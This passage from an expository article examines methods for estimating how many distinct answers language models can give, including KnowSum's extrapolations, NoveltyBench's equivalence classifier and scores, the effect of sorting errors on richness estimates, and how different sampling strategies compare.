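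The paper also proves that if t is at least k − 1, the forecast number of unseen items cannot exceed e^(kt/(t+1)) times the number seen. It presents this bound as a way k controls the estimate's growth, but the bound also caps the estimate regardless of how much the model knows.

### Three times ahead and a hundred times ahead

To test the forecasts, the researchers treated a random half, third or quarter of the lists as the sample and predicted how many new theorems the rest would contain. They repeated each split 100 times. The predictions closely matched the true numbers for both theorems and diseases. These splits correspond to t = 1, 2 and 3, so the tests support forecasts at those values of t.

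A method can do well at t = 3 and badly at t = 100. Suppose the number of different items is proportional to the square root of the sample size, so new items never stop appearing. For every 1,000 different items seen, about 500 would have appeared once, 125 twice, 63 three times and 39 four times. The table compares the true number of new items with the formula's forecast for k = 8.

| t | True number of new items | Forecast |
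|---|---|---|
| 1 | 414 | 414 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 13 | 2,742 | 1,789 |
| 100 | 9,050 | 2,252 |
| 1,000 | 30,639 | 2,330 |

At t = 3 the forecast is 5% too low, which would look like a success in a held-out test. At t = 100 the forecast is only about a quarter of the true number. KnowSum would estimate that this model has shown 31% of its knowledge, although its supply of items is unlimited.

The choice of k also matters more at long range. Changing k from 6 to 10 raises the forecast from 903 to 974 at t = 3, and from 1,875 to 2,581 at t = 100. In the real data, Li and colleagues found the totals for theorems relatively insensitive to k. Even so, a short-range check is a weak basis for choosing k, because k affects long-range forecasts much more.

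Chance adds a further error. Assuming independent draws, Eriksson estimates the variance of a forecast like this one as the forecast plus the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by its f_s. In the square-root example at t = 100, this gives a standard error of about 740 on a forecast of 2,252, not counting the much larger bias.

Theory gives little support for t = 100 either. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that forecasts can be reliable for every possible distribution up to a t proportional to log n, and that no method can do better. The natural logarithm of 600,000 is 13.3. The constant of proportionality depends on how much error one accepts, so 13 is only a rough limit, but 100 is far above it. If the constant were one, t = 100 would require a sample of about 3 × 10^43 names.

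Their error bound leads to the same conclusion. They divide the error by the number of further draws and square it. Always guessing that half the further draws will be new gives an error of at most 0.25 on this scale. For 600,000 draws and t = 100, the bound for KnowSum's version of the estimator is about 0.83, apart from a constant factor, so it guarantees nothing useful. For this case they would recommend a cutoff of k = 13, which is outside the range Li and colleagues tried. All these results are for the worst possible distribution, and errors on real data may well be smaller.

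Eriksson tested the estimator in simulations on less extreme distributions, using samples of 1,000 draws and slightly different smoothing. For words drawn at random from *Hamlet*, intervals meant to contain the true number 95% of the time contained it 86% of the time at t = 2 and 15% at t = 5. For American surnames, the figures were 48% and 0%. The intervals allowed for chance but not for bias, which quickly dominates the error as t increases.

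For longer forecasts, Eriksson assumes a power law, under which the number of different items grows as a fixed power α of the sample size. Estimating α as the number of singletons divided by the number of items seen, S, gives a forecast of

S · ((1 + t)^α − 1)

In the square-root example, α is 0.5 and the forecast is exactly right. On real data, this method did not consistently beat the others, even for long-range forecasts.

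A power law cannot hold forever for verified theorems, because the reference works contain only 2,558 entries with "theorem" in the name, by the paper's count. No model's total can be higher. This limit comes from the verification step and doesn't show where a model would run out of theorems. If the matches are correct, the true total could be anywhere from 1,432 to 2,558 for Llama-3-70B and from 120 to 2,558 for Claude.

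The researchers already have data for a much harder test. They could treat 300 of GPT-4o's 30,000 lists as the sample and predict how many new theorems the other 29,700 contain, which would be a forecast at t = 99. The smaller sample would make prediction harder, but the result would show whether the formula works at a distance comparable to the one at which they use it.

### Twenty names from one list

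A model seldom names the same theorem twice in one list, but this does little harm with thousands of lists, as with a large crowd of workers naming states. A greater concern is that rare theorems may come in groups. For instance, a list that includes some topology might contain three theorems that appear in no other list, adding three singletons at once.

Eriksson's results for observations that arrive in sets cover this case. For forecasts up to t = 1, the plain Good–Toulmin series is still right on average, no matter how the items within a list depend on each other, but its error can be larger. The worst-case bound on the typical error for 30,000 lists of 20 is about 4.5 times the bound for 600,000 independent names.

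It is therefore safer to treat the sample as 30,000 lists than as 600,000 names. The natural logarithm of 30,000 is 10.3, which makes t = 100 slightly harder to justify.

### When nearly everything is a singleton

KnowSum's largest totals come from a task in which the models answered questions instead of listing items. Li and colleagues gave them 340 biomedical questions written by experts, along with relevant passages from research articles. When a model answered correctly, they credited it with all the subject keywords that librarians had attached to the articles linked to that question. They then estimated how many keywords the model would collect from a hundred times as many similar questions. They credited GPT-4o with 2,351 keywords and estimated a total of 19,965.

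For all nine models, the share of keywords seen was between 0.10 and 0.15. This range follows almost entirely from the cutoff k, so it is little evidence about the models. If every item is a singleton, the formula multiplies the number of items by a constant. At t = 100, the share seen is then 0.147 for k = 6, 0.116 for k = 8 and 0.096 for k = 10. The next table compares the reported totals with the totals these constants give.

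| Model | k | Keywords seen | Reported total | Total if all were singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 630 | 6,596 | 6,597 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 2,290 | 19,744 | 19,812 |
| Llama-3-3B | 8 | 1,653 | 14,199 | 14,301 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 2,023 | 17,230 | 17,502 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 1,850 | 15,733 | 16,006 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 2,351 | 19,965 | 20,340 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8 | 1,928 | 14,270 | 16,680 |
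| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1,585 | 10,710 | 10,771 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 2,222 | 14,898 | 15,100 |

Eight of the nine totals are within 2% of the all-singletons value, and Mistral's matches it almost exactly. Qwen and Gemini have the highest shares seen because the researchers used k = 6 for them, and Mistral has the lowest because they used k = 10. If they had used k = 10 for Gemini, its total would have risen from 14,898 to roughly 23,000, the highest of the nine if the others stayed the same.

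Surprisingly, almost no keywords repeat, even though general ones such as "Humans" apply to a large share of medical articles. Because the models read the relevant passages before answering, the number of different keywords depends heavily on how varied the experts' questions are, and only partly on what a model knows.

The open-ended tasks showed a similar pattern. For seven of the nine models, the share seen was between 0.21 and 0.24 on both tasks. The paper suggests that models in general express only a modest part of their potential. But all these estimates used a cutoff of k = 6, at which the formula gives a share between 0.22 and 0.24 for any model whose answers follow a power law with 70 to 75% singletons. Such a model would never run out of new answers, so a share of 23% doesn't imply that the remaining 77% is a definite quantity.

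### Knowledge or willingness to vary

Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 120 different theorems, while Llama-3-3B, a small model that can run on a laptop, named 1,035. Claude probably didn't know fewer theorems, but its lists were very similar. If it produced about 5,000 lists, each of its eight most common theorems appeared in at least 80% of them. For Gemini, the figure was at least 90%. Llama-3-70B's most common theorem appeared only about 20,000 times in 30,000 lists, which left more room for other theorems.

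The dream jobs show the same contrast. In 1,000 answers, Gemini described 3 different jobs and DeepSeek 7, while Llama-3-3B described 770. Li and colleagues attribute the low numbers to more deterministic generation, meaning these models tend to give the same answer each time. That explanation could also apply to the theorems.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. So did turning off nucleus sampling, which limits each choice to the most likely words. This is further evidence that the estimate does not measure the model's total knowledge, because changing these settings leaves the model's parameters, and therefore its knowledge, the same.

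The estimates were also higher when the researchers requested 20 theorems at a time instead of 10, and when they gave fuller instructions. They describe the fuller prompt as clearer, but it also asked for variety and rare theorems, which the shorter one did not, so some of the increase may come from asking for something different. KnowSum measures one output space, and a model can know a great deal outside it.

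Other ways of asking can draw many more answers from a model. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2025) describes recursive querying, in which the answers to one question supply the subjects of the next. This method produced 101 million statements about more than 2.9 million things from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. Some of the statements are false, so the total is not a count of facts, but it shows that repeatedly asking for a list can miss most of what a model can state.

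*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* compares several ways of exploring what models know. The most effective was to divide a subject into topics and subtopics and ask about each. With these methods, larger models consistently yielded more knowledge than smaller ones. KnowSum also ranks the larger of the two Llama models higher, but it ranks several small models far above larger ones from other companies.

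A model can also hold a correct answer without giving it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* examines the probabilities models assign to possible next words. When a model gave an answer that was wrong or expressed uncertainty, the correct answer was often among the likely candidates.

A researcher could measure a model's knowledge of theorems more directly by asking it to state the theorem for each of the 2,558 names listed in the reference works and having someone check the answers. This would show how many of these theorems the model knows, without extrapolation. It would not show how many the model would mention unprompted, which is closer to what KnowSum measures.

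### The authors' limits and later work

Li and colleagues limit their claims to knowledge that can be counted as separate items, and note that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it. They doubt that the method would work yet for proof techniques, because a computer cannot easily tell which techniques a proof uses or whether two proofs use the same one. They also want to extract the unseen items, not just estimate how many there are.

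Two months later, in a talk titled *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li (2025) added some open questions. One was what to do if the number of items grows over time. Another was whether such estimates could show when a data set is large enough, so that people could stop collecting data or concentrate on rare cases.

Members of the same research group used the estimator more cautiously in *UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) to choose which worked examples to include in a prompt. They grouped the available examples by the model's internal representation of them, then favoured sets that covered many groups and seemed likely to lead to more. By default they extrapolated by a factor of only five, and they set negative forecasts to zero.

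The forecast helped on some tasks. With one small Llama model, counting only the groups already covered gave 54.3% accuracy on a set of conversational requests, and adding the forecast raised this to 57.1%. On a set of banking questions, accuracy was 74.6% with or without the forecast. In another test on these questions, raising t from 2 to 8 barely changed accuracy. Here the forecast only has to rank one set of examples above another, so it can be useful even when its value is far off.

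## NoveltyBench: when do two answers count as the same?

Li and colleagues could use reference works to decide whether two names meant the same theorem, but no reference work lists every possible joke, horse name or opinion about cars. For answers like these, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a rule in *NoveltyBench*, published in April 2025. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other.

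Answers that don't differ in this sense are functionally equivalent. For example, two versions of a story with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. So do two answers that differ only in style, tone or length.

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. Its authors wrote 100 of them. Each of these asks for a random choice (such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die), a fact with many right answers, a piece of creative writing or an opinion. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, without seeing its earlier answers.

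Eight of the authors also answered the 100 handwritten prompts. They named eight different cars when asked for the best car to buy in 2023, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper were the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. They named seven different mathematicians when asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a major mathematics prize. Four of GPT-4o's five printed answers were Maryam Mirzakhani, and the other was Terence Tao.

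### Teaching a classifier the rule

Ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts are too many for people to sort for every model, so the authors labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different. They used 1,000 pairs to train DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, and kept the other 100 for testing.

The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the 100 test pairs. An appendix gives 71%, but both places report an F1 score of 0.811, which fits only the higher figure. F1 equals 2P/(2P + E), where P is the number of correctly identified positive pairs and E is the number of errors. With 21 errors and 45 correct positives, F1 is 90/111, or 0.811. With 29 errors, the nearest possible values are 0.810 and 0.813. Because the test used only 100 pairs, the 79% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

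The program groups a model's answers one at a time. It compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of each existing class and puts it in the first class where the classifier finds a match. If there is no match, the answer starts a new class.

The number of classes can depend on the order of the answers, because two answers that each match a third don't always match each other. Suppose a model suggests three Mother's Day gifts: flowers, chocolates, and flowers with chocolates. The classifier might match the combined gift with each of the others but keep flowers and chocolates apart. If the combined gift comes last, the program always finds two classes. If it comes earlier, it already shares a class with one of the single gifts when the last answer arrives. The program then finds one class or two, depending on which member of that class it happens to pick for the comparison. The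 average over all possible orders is 1.67 classes.

The rule itself isn't symmetrical either. Someone who has seen "flowers" may benefit from "flowers with chocolates", but someone who sees them in the reverse order learns little from the second answer. A classifier that gives one label per pair can't capture this difference.

Errors also accumulate across comparisons. Suppose the classifier is wrong about one pair in five, in either direction, and its errors are independent. Ten answers that are all different would then form about 5.5 classes on average, because each new answer has several chances of a false match. Ten equivalent answers would form about two. Real errors are probably less damaging, since very different answers should be easier to tell apart, and two models did score above 5.5. But a classifier with 79% accuracy can still make varied models look less varied and repetitive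 models look more varied.

### Counting answers and rewarding good ones

The main score, distinct_k, is the number of equivalence classes among k answers. This is the height of the accumulation curve after k independent samples, and k = 10 covers only the beginning of the curve.

A model could get a high score by writing varied nonsense, so a second score, utility_k, also takes quality into account. It assumes that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability p, which the authors set at 0.8. The score is

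((1 − p)/(1 − p^k)) · Σ p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i

where the sum runs over the k answers. The term new_i is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 if it doesn't, and u_i is its quality from 1 to 10, as estimated by a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1. With ten answers, the first has a weight of 0.224 and the tenth a weight of 0.030. If every answer has a quality of 8, ten different answers score 8, and ten equivalent ones score only 1.79.

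The authors tested twenty models. The table gives the average scores for ten of them.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
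| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model, gave the most varied answers, but their quality was so low that its utility was below GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all twenty models. Larger models in the same family tended to give less varied answers, although the largest Llama gave more distinct answers than the 70B version.

The NoveltyBench website lists the same utility scores as the paper, but every count of distinct answers is 1.00 higher, at 3.88 for GPT-4o and 2.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A program that numbers the classes from zero and reports the last number as the count would produce this gap. In December 2025, the developers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, re-ran *NoveltyBench* on GPT-4o mini and found 2.62 distinct answers. This supports the paper's 2.65 over the website's 3.65, unless the re-run repeated an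 error in the original code. The ranking is the same either way, but the difference is more than half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in the paper.

The re-run also gave GPT-4o mini a utility of 3.55 instead of 3.11. The developers had used a smaller reward model by default, so a utility score depends partly on which reward model judges quality.

### Asking again, and asking differently

A model with a low score tends to repeat itself, but it may still have many different answers. NoveltyBench tested this by comparing four ways of getting eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro on the handwritten prompts. The methods were repeating the same prompt, paraphrasing it each time, adding a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to give each user a novel answer, and in-context regeneration, which is another name for recall prompting.

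Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only slightly. With in-context regeneration, all three models gave about as many distinct answers as the eight people, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro had higher utility scores than the people. The models could therefore give many answers that they rarely gave without this prompting.

However, the comparison with people is not quite even. Each person answered once, and someone who repeated another person's answer, such as Mirzakhani, wasn't asked for a different mathematician. The people were also all from one institution, and a broader group might well have given more varied answers. We also can't tell from a list of eight answers how many more different ones the models or the people could have given.

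Whether asking for a different answer helps also depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, collected five answers per prompt from five models. On questions with only one correct answer, general requests for variety produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. On mathematics problems, these requests didn't produce different solution methods, but explicitly asking for a different strategy produced two or three. A recall run can therefore stop producing new answers because the request doesn't specify what should differ.

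A prompt can increase variety without showing the model its earlier answers. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write a random string of characters and use it to choose an answer. On the handwritten prompts, the model averaged 6.19 distinct answers out of eight, compared with 4.70 when simply asked for a diverse answer. On the prompts from real conversations, the average rose from 3.39 to 5.25. The samples remain independent, so the classical estimators can still apply, although the new instruction changes the output space.

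In the same experiment, paraphrasing raised the average to 5.63, a larger effect than in the original tests. But DeepSeek-R1 started at a temperature of 0.6, and increasing the temperature to 1 raised the average almost as much, to 5.57. The original tests already used a temperature of 1, which may have left less for paraphrasing to add.

NoveltyBench scores for newer models are hard to find. All twenty entries on the website date from March 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects results from several creativity tests, but its NoveltyBench column has no score for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

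Recent work with other measures still finds repetition. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, tested three open-weight models on four creative tasks, with another model rating the diversity of the answers from 1 to 5. Answers from ordinary sampling scored 1.92. The researchers searched for system prompts that make a model behave in clearly different ways and picked one at random for each answer, which raised the diversity score to 3.43 but lowered quality from 3.72 to 3.30. A single instruction to be original had little effect in the earlier benchmark, so much of this gain may come from using several different instructions.

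### How well automatic tests match human judgement

Jain and colleagues also had eleven people judge, for 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers, whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different. They compared the majority verdict with several automatic measures. The researchers also had three language models judge the pairs, and told them what kind of difference to look for in each type of task, such as a different view in a piece of advice. The table gives the correlation with the human verdict for all the pairs and for four of the seven types of task.

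| Test | All pairs | Facts with several right answers | Random choices | Creative writing | Advice and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

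When yes-or-no verdicts split evenly, a correlation of 0.60 means agreement on 80% of pairs, close to the classifier's original 79%, and a correlation of 0.94 means agreement on 97%. Each type of task had only 15 pairs, so the figures in the separate columns are much less certain than the overall figures.

Word overlap misses rephrasings. For example, "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist", two of GPT-4o's names for a grey filly, have no whole word in common. Word overlap can also miss real differences when the answers share a standard sentence. GPT-4o's sentences naming Mirzakhani and Tao as Fields medallists contain thirteen distinct words between them and share eight, but only the names matter.

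Embeddings, the vectors an encoder produces, handle rephrasing better. But they measure general similarity, and a small change can matter a lot in one task and not at all in another. Dice rolls of 14 and 17 are different answers even when the sentences reporting them are almost identical, while two long retellings of one plot may differ in many details. The 0.8 similarity cutoff that earlier studies used for product and research ideas applies the same standard to every pair.

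Two-way entailment, the rule behind a measure called semantic entropy, treats two answers as the same if each implies the other. It works best for short factual claims. "Buy a RAV4 Hybrid" doesn't imply "buy a RAV4 Hybrid because it uses little fuel", so a strict test would separate two answers that recommend the same car. Riddles and poems often make no claim that could imply another.

A trained classifier can learn a more useful rule, but only from the examples and labels it receives. The NoveltyBench classifier had its lowest correlation, 0.13, on factual questions from its own benchmark. This figure is very rough because it comes from only 15 pairs, but the other tests did much better on the same pairs. The classifier may have done poorly because its 1,000 training pairs were spread over many kinds of request, with few examples of any one kind.

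Language models used as judges came closest to the human verdicts, helped by instructions written for each task. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that their DeBERTa classifier did better than fine-tuned OpenAI models, but they compared it only with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Judges still have difficulty with the tasks that people find difficult. On creative writing, the human annotators agreed with one another only 74% of the time, so a judge cannot match them all. The number of judgements needed is another limit, since comparing every pair among 4,000 answers would take about eight million.

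Matching against an outside database avoids most of these problems when one exists, as it did for theorems. But it discards correct answers that the database lacks, and it counts an item twice if the database lists it under two names. For creative work, *GENIE* instead compares stories with 3,404 other responses to the same kind of prompt, one feature at a time, so it can rate a story's setting as unusual and its plot as ordinary. *NovAScore* splits a document into separate pieces of information and scores each for novelty and importance. Such scores describe partial novelty better than a yes-or-no rule, but they don't sort answers into the classes that a richness estimate needs.

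People seem to agree fairly well on what the rule means. Jain and colleagues gave a second group of eleven annotators the definitions for each task, and the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. So most of the difficulty is in automating the rule, at least outside creative writing.

### Why a good diversity score can still give a bad count

Many studies test a measure on whole sets of answers instead of pairs. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), people sorted ten batches of twenty creative works into as many groups as they thought necessary. An automatic measure called CDiv had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of groups. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.796 between scores from sentence embeddings and human diversity labels, and a single cutoff separated varied sets from repetitive ones with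 89.7% accuracy.

These results support using the measures to rank prompts or models. They are weaker support for using them to estimate richness, because a measure that always produced twice as many groups as people did would still have a perfect correlation. A measure could also produce the right number of groups but put the wrong answers in them. A richness estimator needs the number of classes that appear once and the number that appear twice, and neither test checks these counts.

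A clustering program can even remove all the singletons. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), GPT-5 mini wrote ideas in 200 separate batches of five, for tasks such as sustainable packaging. The number of clusters stopped rising after about 60 batches, which the authors interpret as the end of new conceptual categories. But their program, HDBSCAN, forms clusters only where several ideas lie close together and treats isolated ideas as noise. An idea that appears once can't form a cluster, so f1 and the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass are always zero. New one-off ideas could have kept appearing after the number of clusters stopped rising.

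### One sorting error in fifteen answers

The oil question from the first section shows how much a single error can change the estimates. Its fifteen answers named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. The table gives the effect of six possible errors.

| Sorting error | Classes seen | Missing mass | Total, Chao | Total, bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
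| None | 6 | 0.20 | 8.25 | 7 |
| One mention of Saudi Arabia split off | 7 | 0.27 | 11 | 9 |
| Saudi Arabia split into two groups of four | 7 | 0.20 | 9.25 | 8 |
| Iran's two mentions separated | 7 | 0.33 | 19.5 | 12 |
| Russia merged into Saudi Arabia | 5 | 0.13 | 6 | 5.33 |
| Russia merged with Qatar | 5 | 0.07 | 5.17 | 5 |
| Iran merged into Saudi Arabia | 5 | 0.20 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

Splitting one paraphrase off the largest class raises Chao's total from 8.25 to 11, and merging one singleton into that class lowers it to 6. Dividing Saudi Arabia into two equal groups misplaces four answers instead of one, but raises the total by only 1 because f1 and f2 stay the same. Separating Iran's two mentions more than doubles the total, because it creates two singletons and removes one of only two doubletons. Errors that create or remove rare classes therefore change the total most. A merger can even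 raise the total, as merging Iran into Saudi Arabia does, because it removes a doubleton even though it leaves fewer classes.

Common answers are still a major source of error, because each repetition is another chance to create a false singleton. Suppose a model has only 20 possible answers and has given all of them many times in 1,000 samples. If the sorting program wrongly puts 1% of the samples in separate new classes, it adds ten false singletons to the 20 real classes. The bias-corrected formula then estimates 30 + 10·9/2 = 75 classes. With 10,000 samples and the same error rate, the program would create 100 false singletons and the estimate would be 5,070. More sampling makes the estimate worse, and the accumulation curve never levels off.

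False merges can make the number of classes level off even when the model keeps giving new answers. Suppose instead that every answer is new, but the program has a 1% chance of wrongly matching it with each existing class. After 1,000 answers the program would have found about 240 classes, and after 4,000 about 370. By then only about one answer in forty would start a new class.

Biologists who identify microbes from DNA have a similar problem, because a sequencing error can look like a rare new species. One remedy is to ignore the observed number of species seen only once and estimate the true number from the species seen two, three and four times. That can't work for the oil question, because no country appears three or four times.

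For a longer run, people could check every singleton against the other classes and check that the two answers in each doubleton belong together. Singletons that the program has merged into large classes are harder to find, but a random sample of the answers in those classes can be used to estimate their number. If two answers in a sample of 100 belong to no known class, a run with 1,000 answers in large classes probably contains about twenty such answers, which could change the estimate completely.

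## Three ways of asking: separate samples, one long list, one item at a time

How a researcher asks for answers can change the count as much as how they sort them. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of getting several solutions to the same problem. The first is parallel sampling, another name for independent sampling. The second is enumeration, in which the model writes several different solutions in one reply. The third is iterative sampling, which is recall prompting, one solution at a time.

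### Several solutions to one problem

The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Each problem has one correct answer but may have several solution methods. They tested five small Qwen3 models at a temperature of 0.6.

To measure variety, they had a larger model reduce each solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18. They divided the number of different steps by the total number of steps in the set of solutions. The table gives this share and the average accuracy of the answers.

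| Model | Accuracy, parallel | Accuracy, enumeration | Accuracy, iterative | Distinct steps, parallel | Distinct steps, enumeration | Distinct steps, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 90% | 87% | 33.1% | 56.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 90% | 91% | 34.7% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 92% | 73% | 31.5% | 57.1% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92% | 90% | 89% | 47.7% | 61.2% | 55.6% |
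| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89% | 73% | 87% | 30.7% | 64.5% | 62.0% |

Both alternatives produced more varied steps than parallel sampling for every model, and more varied wording. Accuracy usually fell by four percentage points or less, but in two cases it fell much further, to 73%. Troshin and colleagues suggest that some of the loss came from answers their program could not read.

The more varied sets did not solve more problems. Parallel sampling had the highest problem coverage for all five models, between 93% and 96%, compared with between 83% and 92% for iterative sampling.

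The three methods also differ in how much time and computation they take. Parallel sampling is fastest if enough processors are available, because they can work on all the solutions at once. Enumeration needs only one call, and a model that reasons before answering does so once for the whole list, but the long reply slows generation. Iterative sampling needs a separate call for each solution, and each call must wait for the one before, but the researcher controls how many solutions the model gives.

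### How much of the variety is real

The paper compares the methods "under matched budgets", but the sets of solutions differed in size. The researchers expected five solutions from parallel and iterative sampling and received between 4.2 and 5.0 on average. The enumeration prompt didn't specify a number, and the models gave between 2.3 and 3.9.

This favours enumeration, because the share of distinct steps tends to fall as a set grows. If all the solutions are identical and no step repeats within a solution, a set of two scores 50% and a set of five scores 20%. Multiplying each share by the number of solutions gives a rough total, measured in solutions, that adjusts for set size. A total of 2 means the set has as many different steps as two solutions that share no steps.

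By this measure, parallel sampling produced 1.4 to 2.4 solutions' worth of different steps, enumeration 1.5 to 2.2, and iterative sampling 2.6 to 3.9. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, enumeration produced fewer different steps than parallel sampling (1.9 against 2.4). Iterative sampling therefore has a much clearer advantage over parallel sampling than enumeration does.

Different steps do not always mean different methods. The paper illustrates its measure with a problem about boxes. One solution divides 240 by 0.4 and another divides 240 by 2/5, and the measure counts these as different steps. The second solution then miscalculates 3/5 of 600 as 280, which counts as another different step. The three solutions in the example score 67%, but they would score 33% if the measure treated 2/5 as 0.4 and the arithmetic were correct.

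*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of solutions that reached the same answer to problems from the same collection, using a rule based on the stated arithmetic and a language model as a judge. The judge examined 100 pairs that the rule had labelled as different derivations and classified 87 as differing only on the surface. The judge may have been too strict, but counts based on arithmetic steps probably include many solutions that a teacher would call the same.

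### What changes when the model sees its earlier answers

Parallel samples all come from one distribution, p(y | c), where c is the prompt and y is an answer. In a list, the probability of each answer depends on the answers before it:

p(y₁ | c) · p(y₂ | c, y₁) · p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) · …

In iterative sampling, as in enumeration, each answer depends on the earlier ones, but the request for something different is also repeated before every answer. In enumeration, even the first answer may differ from an ordinary one, because the prompt has already asked for several.

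Earlier answers in a long list may lead the model to answers that it would almost never have given first, so the frequencies in the list don't show how common the answers are under the plain prompt. A researcher could work back to the original probabilities if the only effect of an earlier answer were to prevent its own repetition, as CrowdGather assumes.

Earlier answers can also give a model useful information. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had models translate pairs of consecutive sentences, then asked them to "translate again for a better version". On the first attempt, a sentence got a worse translation when it came first in its pair than when it came second. On the next attempt, the gap nearly disappeared. They attribute this to the model having its earlier translations of both sentences in view on the next attempt, whereas when it first translates the first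 sentence, it has not yet translated the second.

### Questions with a known set of answers

A researcher can calculate coverage by count directly for a question such as "Name a US state". CoverageQA is a collection of such questions, each with many equally valid answers. *SimpleStrat* (2024) used it to measure how many of the valid answers a model gives in 100 separate samples.

One question was to name one of the five Great Lakes. Even at a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o named Lake Huron only once in 100 samples and never named Lake Ontario. If it had been equally likely to name each lake, the chance of missing at least one would have been about one in a billion.

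The standard estimators would not detect the missing lake. If every other answer appeared at least twice, Huron is the only singleton, so the estimated missing mass is 1%. The bias-corrected version of Chao's formula estimates zero unseen answers, because its numerator is 1·0.

SimpleStrat is meant to reach such answers by dividing the possibilities into groups, or strata. According to *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models* (Wong, 2026), the model first suggests properties that split the answers into roughly equal groups, such as whether a state lies east or west of the Mississippi. It then estimates what share of the answers falls in each group. Finally, a program picks a group at random, weighted by these shares, and asks the model for an answer from that group.

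To see why this helps, suppose western states receive 90% of a model's answers and one eastern state receives 0.2%, which is 2% of the eastern answers. If half the prompts ask for an eastern state, and the model otherwise keeps its preferences, that state's overall probability rises to 1%. Its chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples rises from 18% to 63%.

SimpleStrat increased coverage by count at every temperature tested, especially at low ones, but lowered the share of correct answers by about 10%. As with String Seed of Thought, the samples are still independent if the strata and their shares stay fixed, but they represent the output space of this mixture of prompts rather than that of the original question.

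### Two or three valid readings, two hundred samples

Ambiguous questions are a harder test with known answers. "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" could mean that the managers work in New York or that the employees do. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* used 100 questions like this from the Ambrosia dataset, where annotators wrote a database query for each valid reading. Of these questions, 56 had two readings and 44 had three.

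The researchers had Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, write queries in separate samples. They counted a reading as found if at least one query returned exactly the same result as the annotators' query. The table gives the average share of readings found in pools of different sizes.

| Temperature | 25 samples | 100 samples | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 30.5% | 31.9% |
| 1.0 | 31.1% | 35.6% | 38.4% |
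| 1.3 | 32.6% | 38.5% | 41.8% |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 36.1% | 39.1% |

A model that chose evenly among three readings and wrote correct queries would almost always find all three within 25 samples. Gemma found fewer than half of the readings in 200 samples, even at the best temperature. Raising the temperature helped up to 1.3, but above that the pools contained fewer valid readings, probably because the model made more mistakes in its queries.

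The growth also showed no sign of stopping. At a temperature of 1, doubling the pool twice, from 25 to 100 samples, added 4.5 percentage points, or about 2.3 per doubling. The next doubling, to 200, added 2.8. The curve looks increasingly flat on an ordinary graph because each doubling takes twice as many samples as the last.

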